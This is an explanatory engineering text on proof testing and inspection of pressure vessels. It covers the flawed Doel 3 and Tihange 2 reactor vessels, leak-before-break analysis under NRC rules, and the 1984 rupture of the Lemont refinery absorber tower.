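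In *Proof Testing Aluminum and Titanium Thin-Walled Tubes for Aerospace Applications*, Davis, McElroy and colleagues simulated proof tests of small tubes with lengthwise cracks in the outer surface, because engineers often use such tests in place of inspection. For semicircular cracks, the simulations predicted no fractures, even with a crack through 99 percent of the wall. A tube failed only when the pressure was high enough to make the metal yield, and in aluminium that pressure was about the same for a crack through half of the wall as for one through almost all of it.

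A proof test can also screen for cracks that have not yet formed. AFGROW lists an Air Force test for C-141 transport landing gear that had absorbed hydrogen during refurbishment. Engineers held the gear's cylinders under load for 500 hours so that any hydrogen cracks would start and grow to failure on the ground.

### Using both

An owner gains a lot by using both methods because they miss different cracks. In the worked vessel's invented example, one vessel in 100 had a crack 0.22 inches deep, and the proof test cut that to about one in 500. If inspectors then find nine in ten of the remaining cracks, about one vessel in 5,000 still has one. This assumes the cracks that survive the test are no harder to see than the others.

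Cracks may be easier to see after a proof test, because the overload can stretch them open. Parker and colleagues describe a trial of magnetic particle inspection, in which iron powder gathers at cracks in magnetised steel. On freshly machined specimens, the inspectors did too poorly to establish a 90/95 size, the crack size detected with 90% probability at 95% confidence. After etching and a proof load, they did well enough to establish one. The trial did not separate the effect of the load from that of the etching.

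Inspecting after the test has the further advantage that it can find cracks the test has torn deeper. When nobody could reach the inside of a finished vessel, the Shuttle's fracture plan allowed inspectors to examine the parts before assembly instead, if a calculation showed that a crack just too small for them to find would not grow in the proof test. Inspecting before the test can also find a repairable crack that would otherwise burst the vessel.

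Acoustic emission lets a crew look for cracks during the test. When a crack grows, it releases a burst of sound, mostly too high-pitched for people to hear, that travels through the metal. Sensors fixed to the wall pick it up, and the differences in arrival time show where it came from. Suppose two sensors are 3 metres apart, the crack lies on the line between them, and sound travels along the wall at 3,000 metres a second. If the sound reaches one sensor 0.2 milliseconds before the other, its path to that sensor is 0.6 metres shorter, so the crack is 1.2 metres from the nearer sensor.

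Monitoring signals from the vessel during the test is most useful in tough metal, where a crack may tear and stop without breaking the vessel. The crew can halt the test if the signals grow more frequent while the pressure is steady, and inspectors can later examine the places the signals came from. Wuriti, Chattopadhyaya and Tessy, whom Davis and colleagues cite, applied the method in 2020 to aerospace pressure vessels made of high-strength steel.

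Acoustic emission testing can also miss cracks, because a crack that does not grow is usually silent, however large it is. Leaks, rubbing supports and yielding metal also make noise, and the strength of a signal is a poor guide to the size of the crack. In many metals, a second loading produces little sound until the pressure passes its previous peak, so crews using this method should monitor the vessel the first time the pressure rises.

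### Counting the flaws that are really there

Both methods in the table start from the worst crack that the inspection or test could have missed, whether or not any vessel has one. In *Proposed Reliability-Based Damage Tolerance Guidelines for Space Systems*, Shimizu, Goyal and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, NASA and SpaceX instead suggest measuring the actual flaws in a sample of parts and calculating how often a part would fail. An analyst can also simulate the inspection. With a standard NASA method, the simulated inspection finds no cracks below the standard size and 90 percent of those above it.

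The difficulty is that the sample must be large. By the same arithmetic as for the 29 cracks, engineers must inspect 230 parts to show with 90 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of parts have no flaw larger than the largest one found. For 99.9 percent of parts, they must inspect 2,302. Shimizu and colleagues suggest 70 inspections to show that a welding or casting process rarely produces flaws. By their table, 70 inspections give only 50 percent confidence about 99 percent of parts, which seems too low for a pressure vessel with people nearby.

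SpaceX had also asked NASA whether it could drop some inspections that rarely found anything. Leser, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, tested the idea on the company's eddy current records for drilled bolt holes. The first search of the database gave a rejection rate above 2 percent. After the team removed duplicates, irrelevant holes, two years of inconsistent records and false alarms, 6 crack-like flaws remained in 33,630 inspections, a rate of about 0.02 percent. Allowing for chance, they put the upper limit at 0.04 percent.

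That is a low rate for one hole, but each part had roughly 100 holes, so about one part in 56 would have had a flaw. The records did not give the size of each flaw, so Leser and colleagues assume that every flaw would have caused a failure, although some would not have.

They also show that a clean record is a weak reason to stop inspecting. If an inspection catches 90 percent of the dangerous flaws, dropping it makes failure from such flaws ten times as likely, however rare they are. To show from inspection records alone that fewer than one part in a million has a flaw, a company would need about 3 million inspections without finding one. The method does not apply to welds, castings or forgings, which vary too much, so it would not cover most pressure vessels.

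## The flaws found in the Doel 3 and Tihange 2 reactor vessels

In 2012, inspectors found thousands of flaws in the steel of two Belgian reactor vessels, at Doel 3 and Tihange 2. Both vessels had passed their factory inspections, and the reactors, run by the utility Electrabel, had joined the grid in 1982 and 1983. Each vessel is about 13 metres tall, with a wall up to 20 cm thick. It holds the nuclear fuel and the water that cools it, which is at 15.5 MPa and about 300°C during operation.

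Nobody planned for a reactor vessel to be replaced, and the plant's safety systems cannot cope if one breaks. In a provisional report of January 2013, Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC, 2013) therefore wanted proof "with certainty" that the vessels would hold in all circumstances.

### What the inspections found

In June 2012 inspectors examined Doel 3 with ultrasound for cracks just beneath the vessel's thin stainless steel lining, because a French reactor had them. They found none, but they picked up thousands of echoes from the steel itself. A second inspection in July covered the full thickness of the wall, and in September inspectors found similar echoes at Tihange 2. FANC gives these counts of "indications", signals that may come from a flaw:

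| Reactor | Lower core shell | Upper core shell | Transition ring | Other forged parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 3 | 7,205 | 857 | 71 | 16 |
| Tihange 2 | 80 | 1,931 | 0 | 24 |

The core shells are the forged rings that surround the fuel. At Doel 3 the indications averaged 10 to 14 mm across, and a few exceeded 20 to 25 mm. Most at Tihange 2 were smaller than 10 mm. Nearly all lay in the inner part of the wall, at depths of up to 120 mm. The inner 100 mm of Doel 3's lower core shell had about two flaws per litre of steel on average and nearly 26 per litre at its worst, according to Electrabel's *Safety Case Report Addendum* (2013).

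At first, Electrabel said that its ultrasonic method tended to overstate the size of flaws. To check this, its engineers inspected a block of similarly flawed steel, then cut it open to measure about 100 of the flaws. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) reports that the results, which arrived in February 2014, showed that the method had undersized a significant number of them. The software could leave out the parts of a flaw that reflected sound weakly. The method was also not sensitive enough to reliably detect tilted flaws deep in each probe's range.

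Electrabel corrected the sizing, lowered the threshold for reporting an echo and used a more sensitive probe. The 2014 inspection then recorded about 60 percent more indications. At Doel 3, the count rose from about 7,200 to about 11,600 in the lower core shell and from about 800 to about 1,400 in the upper, according to a talk at a conference of INRAG (2018), a group of nuclear risk experts. The largest reported sizes also rose sharply, mainly because the new method merged nearby indications into one. A typical flaw was still 10 to 15 mm across.

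The higher count does not mean that new flaws had formed. When analysts applied the same settings and thresholds to the data from both years, they found no growth. But the reactors had run for less than a year between the two inspections, and FANC accepted that this was too short to prove that the flaws were stable.

### How hydrogen flakes form

FANC and its advisers concluded that the flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, small flat cracks that form as a large piece of steel cools. Molten steel dissolves hydrogen, for example from moisture, but cold steel can hold much less. In a thick forging, some of the hydrogen cannot escape before the steel cools. It gathers at tiny impurities and turns into gas. The gas pressure, together with stresses left by cooling and forging, splits the steel.

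As an ingot freezes, carbon, phosphorus and other elements collect in the last liquid to solidify and leave streaks called ghost lines. Flakes tend to form in these streaks, which forging flattens and stretches along the wall. When Electrabel's engineers cut up the test block, they found that its flakes had started in ghost lines, at inclusions of manganese sulphide. The flakes in a vessel therefore lie almost parallel to the wall, and the engineers expected a tilt of 15 degrees at most.

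The German company Krupp poured the ingots in the 1970s and aimed for no more than 1.5 parts per million of hydrogen. The Dutch company RDM did most of the forging, so Krupp let nearly all the pieces cool to room temperature for the journey to Rotterdam. A company that does both jobs usually forges the steel while it is still hot. Experts from foreign regulators named this cooling as a possible cause of the flakes, along with poor heat treatment. Neither explains why some forgings had thousands of flakes and others, made in much the same way, had almost none. Electrabel later found that the number of flakes correlated fairly well with the size of the ingot and its combined sulphur and hydrogen content.

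### What the factory recorded

RDM inspected the forgings with ultrasound, and its final reports listed no indications in the lower core shells. Inspectors also used magnetic particle testing, but that method finds cracks that cut the surface, so it would not have shown flakes parallel to the surface.

The ultrasonic inspections of the time should have shown the flaws. FANC concluded that the equipment could detect them and that RDM's rules for reporting them were stricter than ASME's. RDM also knew about flakes, since it had rejected a transition ring meant for Tihange 2 because of them. One report of an optional early inspection does mention a large area of indications. The report is filed under Doel 3's upper core shell but may describe the lower one, where inspectors found 7,205 indications in 2012.

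FANC could not prove the obvious explanation, that someone missed the flakes or left them out of the final report. It doubted that RDM or the owner would have accepted a part with thousands of reported flaws.

### Why a pressure test misses flaws parallel to the wall

Hoop stress opens a crack that stands upright in the wall and runs lengthwise, but has almost no effect on one that lies flat, like a gap between the pages of a closed book. For a flaw tilted out of the wall's surface by an angle θ, around a line parallel to the vessel's axis, the part of the hoop stress that pulls its faces apart is

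σ sin²θ

Since K also depends on the square root of the flaw's size, the largest flaw that could survive a pressure test is bigger than the largest upright one by a factor of 1/sin⁴θ:

| Angle between flaw and wall | Share of hoop stress that opens the flaw | Screened size compared with an upright flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 1 |
| 60° | 75% | 1.8 |
| 45° | 50% | 4 |
| 30° | 25% | 16 |
| 15° | 6.7% | 220 |

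The last rows of the table exaggerate, because hoop stress also makes the faces of a tilted flaw slide past each other, which can extend a crack too. But the table also leaves out the water pressure on the inner surface, which works the other way by squeezing the wall and tends to close a flat flaw. In these vessels the hoop stress at operating pressure was about 155 MPa, which would put about 10 MPa of tension across a flake tilted by 15 degrees. The squeeze from the water would cancel most or all of that tension.

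The flakes were also too small for a pressure test to find. ASME's rules for nuclear vessels require a hydrostatic test before service at 1.25 times the design pressure, which would be about 21.5 MPa here and would raise the hoop stress to about 215 MPa. For a round flaw 12 mm across, buried in the wall and standing upright,

K = (2/π) × 215 × √(π × 0.006) ≈ 19 MPa√m

That is about half the toughness assumed earlier for the brittle weld at Wolverhampton, so a single flake, even an upright one, would not have made the vessel fail the test. A test could reveal such flaws only if many of them joined into a much larger crack across the wall.

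FANC's account of the manufacture covers ultrasonic, magnetic, chemical and mechanical tests but does not give a factory test pressure. While the reactors were in service, inspectors checked the welds with ultrasound and looked over the lining every ten years. Some countries also repeat the pressure test every ten years, but by the calculation above, this would not have exposed the flakes.

### The load test of 2013

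FANC nevertheless required a pressure test of both vessels before the reactors could restart. Bel V, its technical subsidiary, wrote that a test should ideally reproduce the most severe load the vessel might undergo, but that a pressure test was the only feasible kind. The foreign experts disagreed about how useful it would be. FANC said the test was meant to show that there was no "unexpected condition" in the vessels, not to confirm the calculations.

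Electrabel removed the fuel, heated the water to about 140°C and raised the pressure. FANC's final report of May 2013 gives peaks of 17.74 MPa at Doel 3 and 17.83 MPa at Tihange 2. At Doel 3 the crew held the pressure near its peak for an hour, lowered it to 15.8 MPa, and raised it again for half an hour.

The design pressure was 17.23 MPa, so Doel 3's proof factor was only 1.03. By the square law, a crack that survived the test could be 94 percent of the critical size at design pressure, and a 3 percent loss of toughness would cancel the margin. Relative to normal operating pressure, the factor was 1.14, which allows a crack 76 percent of the critical size at that pressure. The steel was also far warmer during the test, and therefore probably tougher, than it would be at the inner surface if cold emergency water entered the vessel.

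Acoustic sensors monitored Doel 3 for growing cracks during the test, but the pumps had to keep running to maintain the pressure, and Electrabel found it "impossible to distinguish" the plant's noise from sounds in the steel. The sensors recorded nothing in the most serious category, and most of the activity came before the pressure reached its normal operating level. Repeating the ultrasonic inspection gave better evidence. Inspectors scanned both core shells of Doel 3 and the upper shell of Tihange 2 and found the same number of indications as before, with the same sizes and echo strengths. This shows that the test did not make the flaws grow by an amount that ultrasound could measure, but it is weak evidence about how the flaws would behave in a more severe accident.

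FANC allowed the restart in May 2013, and both reactors were running again in June. If emergency cooling water entered a vessel while its reactor was at power, Electrabel would have to inspect the vessel again before restarting.

### Assessing thousands of flaws one by one

Nobody could repair the flakes inside the wall, so Electrabel had to show that the vessels were safe despite them. Its engineers drew a box around each indication and assumed the largest and most tilted flaw that would fit inside. They calculated K for that flaw in normal operation and in accidents, and compared it with the toughness expected after 40 years of radiation.

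Each flake raises the stress in the steel next to it, and if the steel between two flakes breaks, they become one larger crack, possibly stepped across the wall. Engineers therefore usually assess flaws that lie close together as one. ASME's rules for combining flaws were meant for a few cracks that develop in service, but these vessels had thousands of flaws from manufacture, so Electrabel devised its own rules. Bel V objected that these came from a model of two flaws under pressure alone, while the vessels had dense clusters and would also face sudden changes of temperature. Electrabel did not fully validate its rules, but Bel V accepted that they were cautious enough after seeing detailed three-dimensional calculations for some of the real clusters. In 2014, ultrasound aimed at 45 degrees found no significant cracks joining flakes at different depths.

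Bel V also argued that approving each flaw separately did not show that a vessel with thousands of them was still as safe as a new one should be. It proposed a strict limit to separate the harmless majority from the flaws that needed closer study. In 2013, eleven flaws or groups of flaws in Doel 3 exceeded the limit, and all passed the closer study. In the original 2012 analysis, the smallest margin on allowable flaw size was 10 percent at Doel 3, for a group in the lower core shell, and 64 percent at Tihange 2.

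The engineers tested their method on two bars cut from a flaked block. They chilled the bars to −130°C, to make the steel brittle, and bent them until they broke:

| Bar | Predicted breaking load (kN) | Measured breaking load (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 209 |
| 2 | 79 | 489 |

The prediction for the second bar was so low because the real flake was smaller and less tilted than the box used to represent it. With the flake's true shape, the prediction rose to 189 kN, still well below the measured load. The method erred on the safe side for both bars, though two bars are a small sample. The calculations also predicted little fatigue growth. The highest estimate was 2.2 percent over 40 years, and a more realistic one for Doel 3 was 0.41 percent.

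### The irradiated block that stopped the reactors

Neutrons from the fuel slowly make the vessel's steel more brittle. Engineers track this with a reference temperature, RTNDT, that marks the change from brittle to tough behaviour. If RTNDT rises by 50°C, the steel at any given temperature is about as tough as it used to be at a temperature 50°C lower. Electrabel predicted the rise with a French formula, then added 50°C to allow for the flakes and the impure steel around them.

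Nobody had flaked steel from the vessels themselves, because the samples kept inside each reactor to track ageing came from parts of the forgings far from the flaked zones. Electrabel therefore used VB395, a steam generator shell of similar composition that the French company Areva had rejected in 2012 because it contained many flakes. The flaws whose size was underestimated in the ultrasonic trial were also in a piece of this shell.

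In February 2014 the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN irradiated samples of VB395 in a test reactor, to a dose equal to more than 40 years of service. The samples became significantly more brittle than the formula predicted, and Electrabel could no longer show that its extra 50°C was a cautious allowance. It shut down both reactors in March, about nine months after they had restarted.

The new investigation involved more than 1,500 material tests. Electrabel's *Safety Case 2015* describes further irradiation of VB395 and tests on KS 02, a surviving block from another flawed vessel. Electrabel concluded that VB395 was an outlier and that radiation was unlikely to affect the reactor vessels in the same way, but it still included the block's unusual embrittlement in its new prediction curve. *Material properties of reactor pressure vessel shells* explains how the researchers derived this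 more cautious curve, which FANC accepted.

### Cold water on a hot wall

The most severe case for the vessels was an accident in which a pipe breaks and the emergency system pumps in cold water. Oak Ridge reproduced this kind of thermal shock in thick steel cylinders. It causes tension parallel to the wall, so a flat flake is again partly protected. But the stress is highest near the inner surface, where the steel is coldest and has received the most radiation.

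Electrabel assumed that the water would cool the wall evenly all round. Bel V asked whether a stream of cold water below an inlet pipe could do more harm, but simulations and tests on a model satisfied Bel V that the assumption was conservative. The 2012 analysis also did not count the benefit of warm prestress, which would have made the results more favourable.

Electrabel also took steps so that the accident would be less severe. At Doel 3 it began heating the stored emergency water, first to 30°C and later to more than 40°C. It expected heating to 30°C to raise the allowable flaw size near the inner surface by 20 percent. In the 2015 assessment, more than 99.75 percent of the flaws and groups of flaws in the two vessels passed a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Electrabel analysed the rest in more detail, and FANC found the margins sufficient.

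FANC also asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) to review the safety case, and ORNL made its own calculations with different software. *ORNL Evaluation of Safety Cases for Two Belgian Reactor Pressure Vessels* describes an assessment of the entire flaw population under ASME's rules. ORNL concluded that the vessels would withstand every accident considered in their design "with ample margin".

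This is good evidence that Electrabel had not made a serious mistake in its calculations. It is weaker evidence that the data used in them were right, because the review did not cover the ultrasonic method, and an error in the map of the flaws could have affected both sets of results. Oak Ridge had also worked on the case before, making some probability calculations for Electrabel in 2012, though FANC says that the 2015 work was very different.

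### The case against the restart

Some of the strongest arguments against restarting the reactors come from FANC's own documents. In January 2013 a group of Belgian professors advised that a restart could be justified only if an expert confirmed that the real flaws were no worse than the reported ones. FANC was satisfied on this point in May, but nine months later Electrabel learned that it had underestimated the size of many flaws. Electrabel also relied on good results from VB395 in 2013, arguing that this steel was representative of the reactor vessels, but called it an outlier in 2015 after a bad result.

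Electrabel replies that its 2015 calculations used the larger flaws and the worse embrittlement, and the vessels still passed. Those calculations account for both errors but do not rule out others, and two surprises within nine months of a restart are a reason to want a larger margin.

The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament commissioned *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in Belgian Nuclear Plants Doel-3 and Tihange-2* (2013), which argued that nobody had proved what the flaws were and that they might grow or interact. The factory reports support this doubt, because if the reports were right, the flaws must have appeared in service and their cause could still be active. The group repeated its objections in *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS*, a commentary on FANC's 2015 decision.

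FANC conceded that only cutting up the vessels could establish the flaws' origin for certain. But the flaws' shape, position and angle fitted hydrogen flakes, and they showed no link to the amount of radiation the steel had received, whereas flaws caused by radiation should show one. On this evidence, it is much more likely that a poor factory inspection missed the flaws than that thousands of new cracks formed later and happen to look like flakes.

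The talk at the INRAG conference questioned the flake explanation on other grounds, including whether the steel had contained enough hydrogen. At 1.5 parts per million, a litre of steel holds about 12 milligrams of hydrogen, enough to make roughly 130 millilitres of gas at atmospheric pressure. The worst part of Doel 3 averaged only two thin flakes per litre, so the total amount of hydrogen does not look too small. It is harder to say how much of it would have reached the flakes.

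A separate concern was the toughness of the steel when new, which nobody had measured in the flaked zones of the vessels. Any prediction of the steel's toughness after 40 years starts from that value. The International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015), from the specialists FANC had consulted about embrittlement, includes a minority concern that the margins on this starting value might be inadequate. FANC accepted Electrabel's predictions on the advice of its own technical bodies and the board. The 2015 predictions included a large allowance for radiation, but it may not also cover an error in the starting value.

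Early in 2015, professors Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of Berkeley warned that the flakes could grow in service. They argued that hydrogen from the reactor's cooling water might enter the steel, collect in the flakes as gas and build up pressure until the flakes spread. In its synthesis on this question, FANC (2015) quotes Electrabel's earlier argument that the stress across nearly flat flaws is low in operation. That argument is a weak reply to the professors, because gas inside a flake pushes its faces apart whatever the flake's angle.

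The dispute therefore depends on how much pressure could build up inside the flakes. A flake 12 mm across would need an internal pressure of about 230 MPa, about 15 times the reactor's operating pressure, to reach a K of 20 MPa√m. Electrabel calculated that far too little hydrogen would enter the steel to produce that pressure, and it found no significant amount left in the flakes of the test block. FANC recalled the group of Belgian professors, who heard both sides and received reports from three outside experts, two of whom Bogaerts had suggested. The group asked Electrabel to justify its estimate of the gas pressure as the steel cools, and to add that pressure to the stresses of an emergency cooldown. FANC considered the new calculations adequate. Bel V's *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015) also found the hydrogen hypothesis unconvincing.

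### Later inspections and closure

In November 2015 FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. It required another ultrasonic inspection after the next fuel cycle and at least one every three years after that. These inspections could test the professors' prediction directly, since growing flakes would return stronger or wider echoes. Engie Electrabel's *Hydrogen inclusions* states that inspections continued until the final shutdown and found no change in the flaws. This is much better evidence of stability than the comparison of 2012 with 2014, which covered less than a year of operation, but it does not show how the flaked steel would have behaved in a severe thermal shock.

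Doel 3 closed in September 2022 and Tihange 2 at the end of January 2023, under Belgium's 2003 law on phasing out nuclear power. FANC had ruled out cutting samples from the vessels while the reactors were still expected to operate. Samples from the closed vessels could show whether the flaws are hydrogen flakes and how tough the steel around them was after 40 years.

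## When a leak gives warning before a rupture

A vessel can pass its proof test and inspections and later develop a crack through its wall. If the crack is short enough, the steel beyond its ends holds, and the contents escape in a leak that someone may notice. A crack that is too long spreads rapidly and the vessel bursts. Leak-before-break is the claim that a crack will leak detectably before it is long enough to cause a rupture.

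### How long a crack through the wall can be

Write c for half the length of the crack when it breaks through. The stress intensity at its ends is then

K = Mσ√(πc)

M accounts for the pressure pushing the edges of the slit outward, which increases the load at its ends. M is close to 1 for a short crack in a wide vessel. The vessel leaks without bursting if this K is below the toughness.

AFGROW's steel vessel does not meet this condition, because K jumps from 80 to about 112 ksi√in when a semicircular crack breaks through and no steel is left behind it to share the load. With a toughness of 90 and a stress of 100 ksi, the longest slit the steel can hold is

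2c = (2/π) × (90/100)² = 0.52 inches

The crack is 0.8 inches long when it breaks through, so the vessel bursts without leaking first. (The steel may be a little tougher than 90 in a wall this thin, but it would have to be a quarter tougher to hold.)

The owner could make this vessel leak before it ruptures by cutting the working pressure from 2,000 to about 1,600 psi. A wall 0.62 inches thick would have the same effect at 2,000 psi. A crack has to be longer to pierce a thicker wall, but the stress falls enough to make up for that. With steel that has a toughness of 120 ksi√in, a deep crack that the proof test had missed would also leak before causing a rupture.

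Wilkowski (2009), in *Future Directions for Using the Leak-Before-Break Concept in Regulatory Assessments*, traces the argument to a 1961 paper on missile casings by Irwin, a pioneer of fracture mechanics. Irwin proposed that a cylinder would leak before bursting if the crack's length was less than twice the wall thickness. The force driving such a crack is greater through the wall than along it. The handbook's crack is exactly at this limit and the vessel still bursts, so engineers have to check the toughness of highly stressed steel as well as the shape of the crack.

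Stress left by welding also reduces the crack length that a vessel can withstand. Smith, in *An Analysis of a 100 te Storage Vessel*, calculated critical crack sizes for a British 100-tonne liquefied petroleum gas tank. At operating pressure, the critical size in the weld metal was 92 mm with heat treatment to relieve stress and 25 mm without it. Smith concluded that a stress-relieved tank should leak before a major failure.

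### Noticing the leak and acting on it

A short crack leaves the most time before a rupture, but it also leaks the least. In an elastic wall, the area of the opening is

A = 2πσc²/E

where E is the stiffness of the steel, about 30,000 ksi. A slit half an inch long in the handbook's vessel, just short of critical, would have an opening of less than a square millimetre. If the vessel held water, it would lose roughly 5 litres a minute, or less if friction in the crack slowed the flow. A slit half as long would have a quarter of the area.

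Operators need to detect smaller leaks at some sites than at others. Wilkowski notes that on a remote gas pipeline, an opening of up to 30 percent of the pipe's cross-section might be tolerable. In a nuclear plant, operators want to find a crack while the leak is still small.

Even a small leak can do harm if it goes on long enough. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, inspectors found in 2002 that leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head and left only its thin stainless lining. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered stricter requirements on leakage, and *Barrier Integrity Research Program*, by Kupperman, Sheen and colleagues, reviewed how leak rate relates to crack size.

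Someone also has to lower the pressure before the crack becomes critical. This is easiest with cold water, because the pressure drops as soon as a little escapes. Compressed gas expands as some of it leaks out, so its pressure falls more slowly. With a liquefied gas such as propane, the liquid left in the vessel boils as the contents escape, which keeps the pressure up until much of the liquid has gone.

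The leak-before-break argument fails if a crack grows long while it is still shallow. A crack spreading along the inner surface causes no leak until it breaks through the wall, and by then it may be longer than the critical length. Fatigue from a single small defect usually produces a compact crack, but stress corrosion can start in many places along a weld, and the small cracks then join into a long one. Wilkowski considers long surface cracks around a pipe the greatest threat to leak-before-break.

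### The American rules for nuclear pipes

The NRC used to require designers to assume that a high-pressure pipe could snap in two without warning. A broken pipe whips around and sprays its surroundings, so some plants installed massive restraints and shields. According to EPRI (2005), these were extremely expensive and in most cases hindered inspection of the nearby weld. In 1987 the NRC amended its rules to let owners omit this protection if an approved analysis showed that the probability of a rupture was extremely low.

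The NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007) describes how NRC reviewers should judge a leak-before-break analysis. The plant's owner finds the places in the pipe with the worst combination of stress and material properties, and assumes a crack through the wall at each. The crack must be large enough that, in normal operation, it would leak at ten times the smallest rate the plant's detectors can sense. The factor of ten allows for errors in predicting and measuring the leak, and for particles that might plug the crack.

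The owner then adds the loads from the strongest earthquake after which the plant must still be able to shut down safely, and calculates the critical crack size. This must be at least twice the size of the leaking crack. The leaking crack must also remain stable under 1.4 times the combined loads, unless the owner has already combined them in the most pessimistic way.

Suppose a crack 5 inches long leaks ten times the detectable amount. With a margin of two on length, the critical crack must be at least 10 inches long. If leakage rises with the square of the length, as the opening area does, the shortest detectable crack is about 1.6 inches long. Together, the two margins make the critical length at least six times the shortest detectable length.

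These margins do not protect against a long crack that has not yet leaked, so the NRC excludes pipes where one might form. The owner must show that corrosion, erosion, fatigue, creep and water hammer (a sudden surge of pressure) are unlikely to break the pipe. The metal must not become brittle at any operating temperature, and a pipe with a history of fatigue cracking does not qualify.

Stress corrosion is the hardest of these to exclude. The NRC lists Alloy 600 and its weld metals, 82 and 182, as actively cracking in pressurised water reactors, and recommends against using the two weld metals in new plants of this type. Pipe with a known stress corrosion problem may still qualify if the owner has applied two treatments, such as changing the water chemistry and relieving the weld stresses, and any cracks are within the ASME limits. The NRC was reconsidering this position in 2007.

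Wilkowski pointed out that no design code for nuclear pipes dealt directly with stress corrosion. Better alloys and cleaner water had reduced it, but plants designed for 40 years were expected to run for 60 or more, and nobody could be sure that those measures would last that long. Wilkowski proposed welding new pipes in a sequence that leaves the inner surface in compression, which makes stress corrosion cracks less likely to start there.

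The alternative to fixed margins is to calculate the probability of a rupture. Wilkowski asked specialists in 17 countries about this approach, and most did not want it for new plants, though it seemed more useful for old pipes that were already cracking. The NRC and EPRI have since developed a program, xLPR, that calculates this probability for pipes with stress corrosion.

### Why engineers seldom apply it to reactor vessels

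The NRC procedure covers only pipes and gives no reason for leaving out reactor vessels, but two reasons seem likely. The rule was made to remove pipe restraints, which vessels do not have. It also leaves the requirements for emergency cooling and the containment building unchanged, so a plant still has protection if the leak-before-break analysis of a pipe is wrong. The safety systems cannot cope with a broken reactor vessel, so a plant would not have this protection if the analysis of a vessel were wrong.

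Wall thickness also matters. In a vessel like those at Doel and Tihange, a semicircular crack would not leak until it was 200 mm deep and 400 mm long. At a hoop stress of 155 MPa, its K would be about 130 MPa√m, allowing for bulging. Warm, tough steel could contain such a crack without rupturing. In the Oak Ridge test with a patched flaw, a vessel with a 6-inch wall held its pressure for half an hour after the flaw broke through. Steel embrittled by radiation and chilled by emergency cooling water might rupture, and it would be hard to show that the vessel's metal could never become brittle, as the NRC requires for pipes.

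### The absorber tower at Lemont

On 23 July 1984 a pressure vessel leaked and then burst at Union Oil's refinery in Lemont, Illinois. The explosion and fire killed 17 people and caused more than $100 million in damage, according to Schmeilski (1986), *Factors Affecting Inservice Cracking of Weld Zone in Corrosive Service*. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) investigated for OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, and its findings are in McHenry, Shives and colleagues (1986), *Examination of a Pressure Vessel That Ruptured at the Chicago Refinery*.

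The vessel was a tower 18.8 metres high and 2.6 metres in diameter, with a 25 mm thick carbon steel wall. Liquid propane and butane rose through it at 200 psi (1.4 MPa), while a solution of monoethanolamine (MEA) ran down and absorbed hydrogen sulphide from them. Hydrogen sulphide corrodes steel and releases hydrogen atoms, some of which enter the metal. In 1972, two years after the tower went into service, inspectors found blisters in the second ring of plates from the bottom. The refinery replaced that ring in 1974. The lowest ring was blistering too, and in 1976 the refinery lined most of it with Monel, a nickel-copper alloy.

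The welders who fitted the new ring did not heat the steel before or after welding, and the ASME code did not require it for this steel at this thickness. The metal beside the horizontal welds cooled so fast that it became hard. Each new layer of weld metal softens the steel beneath it, but the last layer, at the inner surface, had no later layer to soften the steel there. Schmeilski reports a hardness there of up to 45 on the Rockwell C scale. Steel at or below 22 resists hydrogen cracking even in severe conditions. McHenry and colleagues found no such hard zones beside the tower's original welds or the vertical welds of the repair, which had cooled more slowly.

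Cracks started in the hard steel at the inner surface, where hydrogen makes steel brittle under tension. They ran straight for a millimetre or two. Beyond that the steel was softer, but hydrogen gas collected at impurities and split the metal from within, much as it does when flakes form in a forging. The splits joined into a zigzag crack that grew outward. By 1984, four large cracks took up about a third of the circumference. The longest was 800 mm, 32 times the wall thickness, and had grown nearly all the way through.

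Some cracking may date from the repair. In a welding trial at NBS, steel from the tower cracked when the team charged it with hydrogen and welded it at about 1°C without preheating. Dry, uncharged samples welded at room temperature did not crack. McHenry and colleagues still concluded that the cracks probably developed in service, because there were too many for cracking during welding to explain.

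### Fifteen minutes of warning

A worker noticed the leak and told the unit's operator, who found a plume of vapour about 6 metres long. The refinery's whistle sounded at 5:38 pm. The operator tried to close the inlet valve, but the plume blocked the ladder fixed to the tower. The operator put on breathing apparatus, fetched another ladder and partly closed the valve, then saw that the leak had grown. According to Schmeilski, the crack had lengthened from about 6 inches to about 2 feet. The fire crew was just arriving. As the operator ran, the tower tore apart, and at 5:53 the escaping vapour exploded. The upper 14 metres of the tower landed about a kilometre away.

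The tower leaked before it broke, and people noticed and responded within minutes. But closing the inlet could not quickly lower the pressure in a vessel full of liquefied gas, and a quarter of an hour was not enough time to empty it. The leak also brought people towards the tower. When a crack is already growing in a vessel of flammable gas, it is safer to get everyone away, unless operators can shut off and depressurise the vessel from a distance.

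A propane leak may even weaken the steel, because the liquid chills the metal as it evaporates. McHenry and colleagues included toughness tests at −40°C because the crack tip could have become that cold.

### Why the tower did not just leak

The stress that pulled the crack open ran along the tower's axis and was only 35 MPa, less than a tenth of the steel's strength. The leak began when the metal left behind the crack could no longer carry the load. McHenry and colleagues used the same rule as the Apollo 13 panel, with a tensile strength of about 500 MPa:

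crack depth / wall thickness = 1 − 35/500 = 0.93

About 250 mm of the crack was that deep and gave way first. The rest was nearly as deep, so the thin strip of metal behind it kept tearing until the slit was 800 mm long.

The team calculated that the load would open the tip of a slit that long by 0.064 mm. Samples of the steel had withstood openings of at least 0.17 mm, so on that comparison the tower should have kept leaking without rupturing. The team then repeated the test on samples charged with hydrogen. These failed at between 0.064 and 0.096 mm, which made a rupture plausible.

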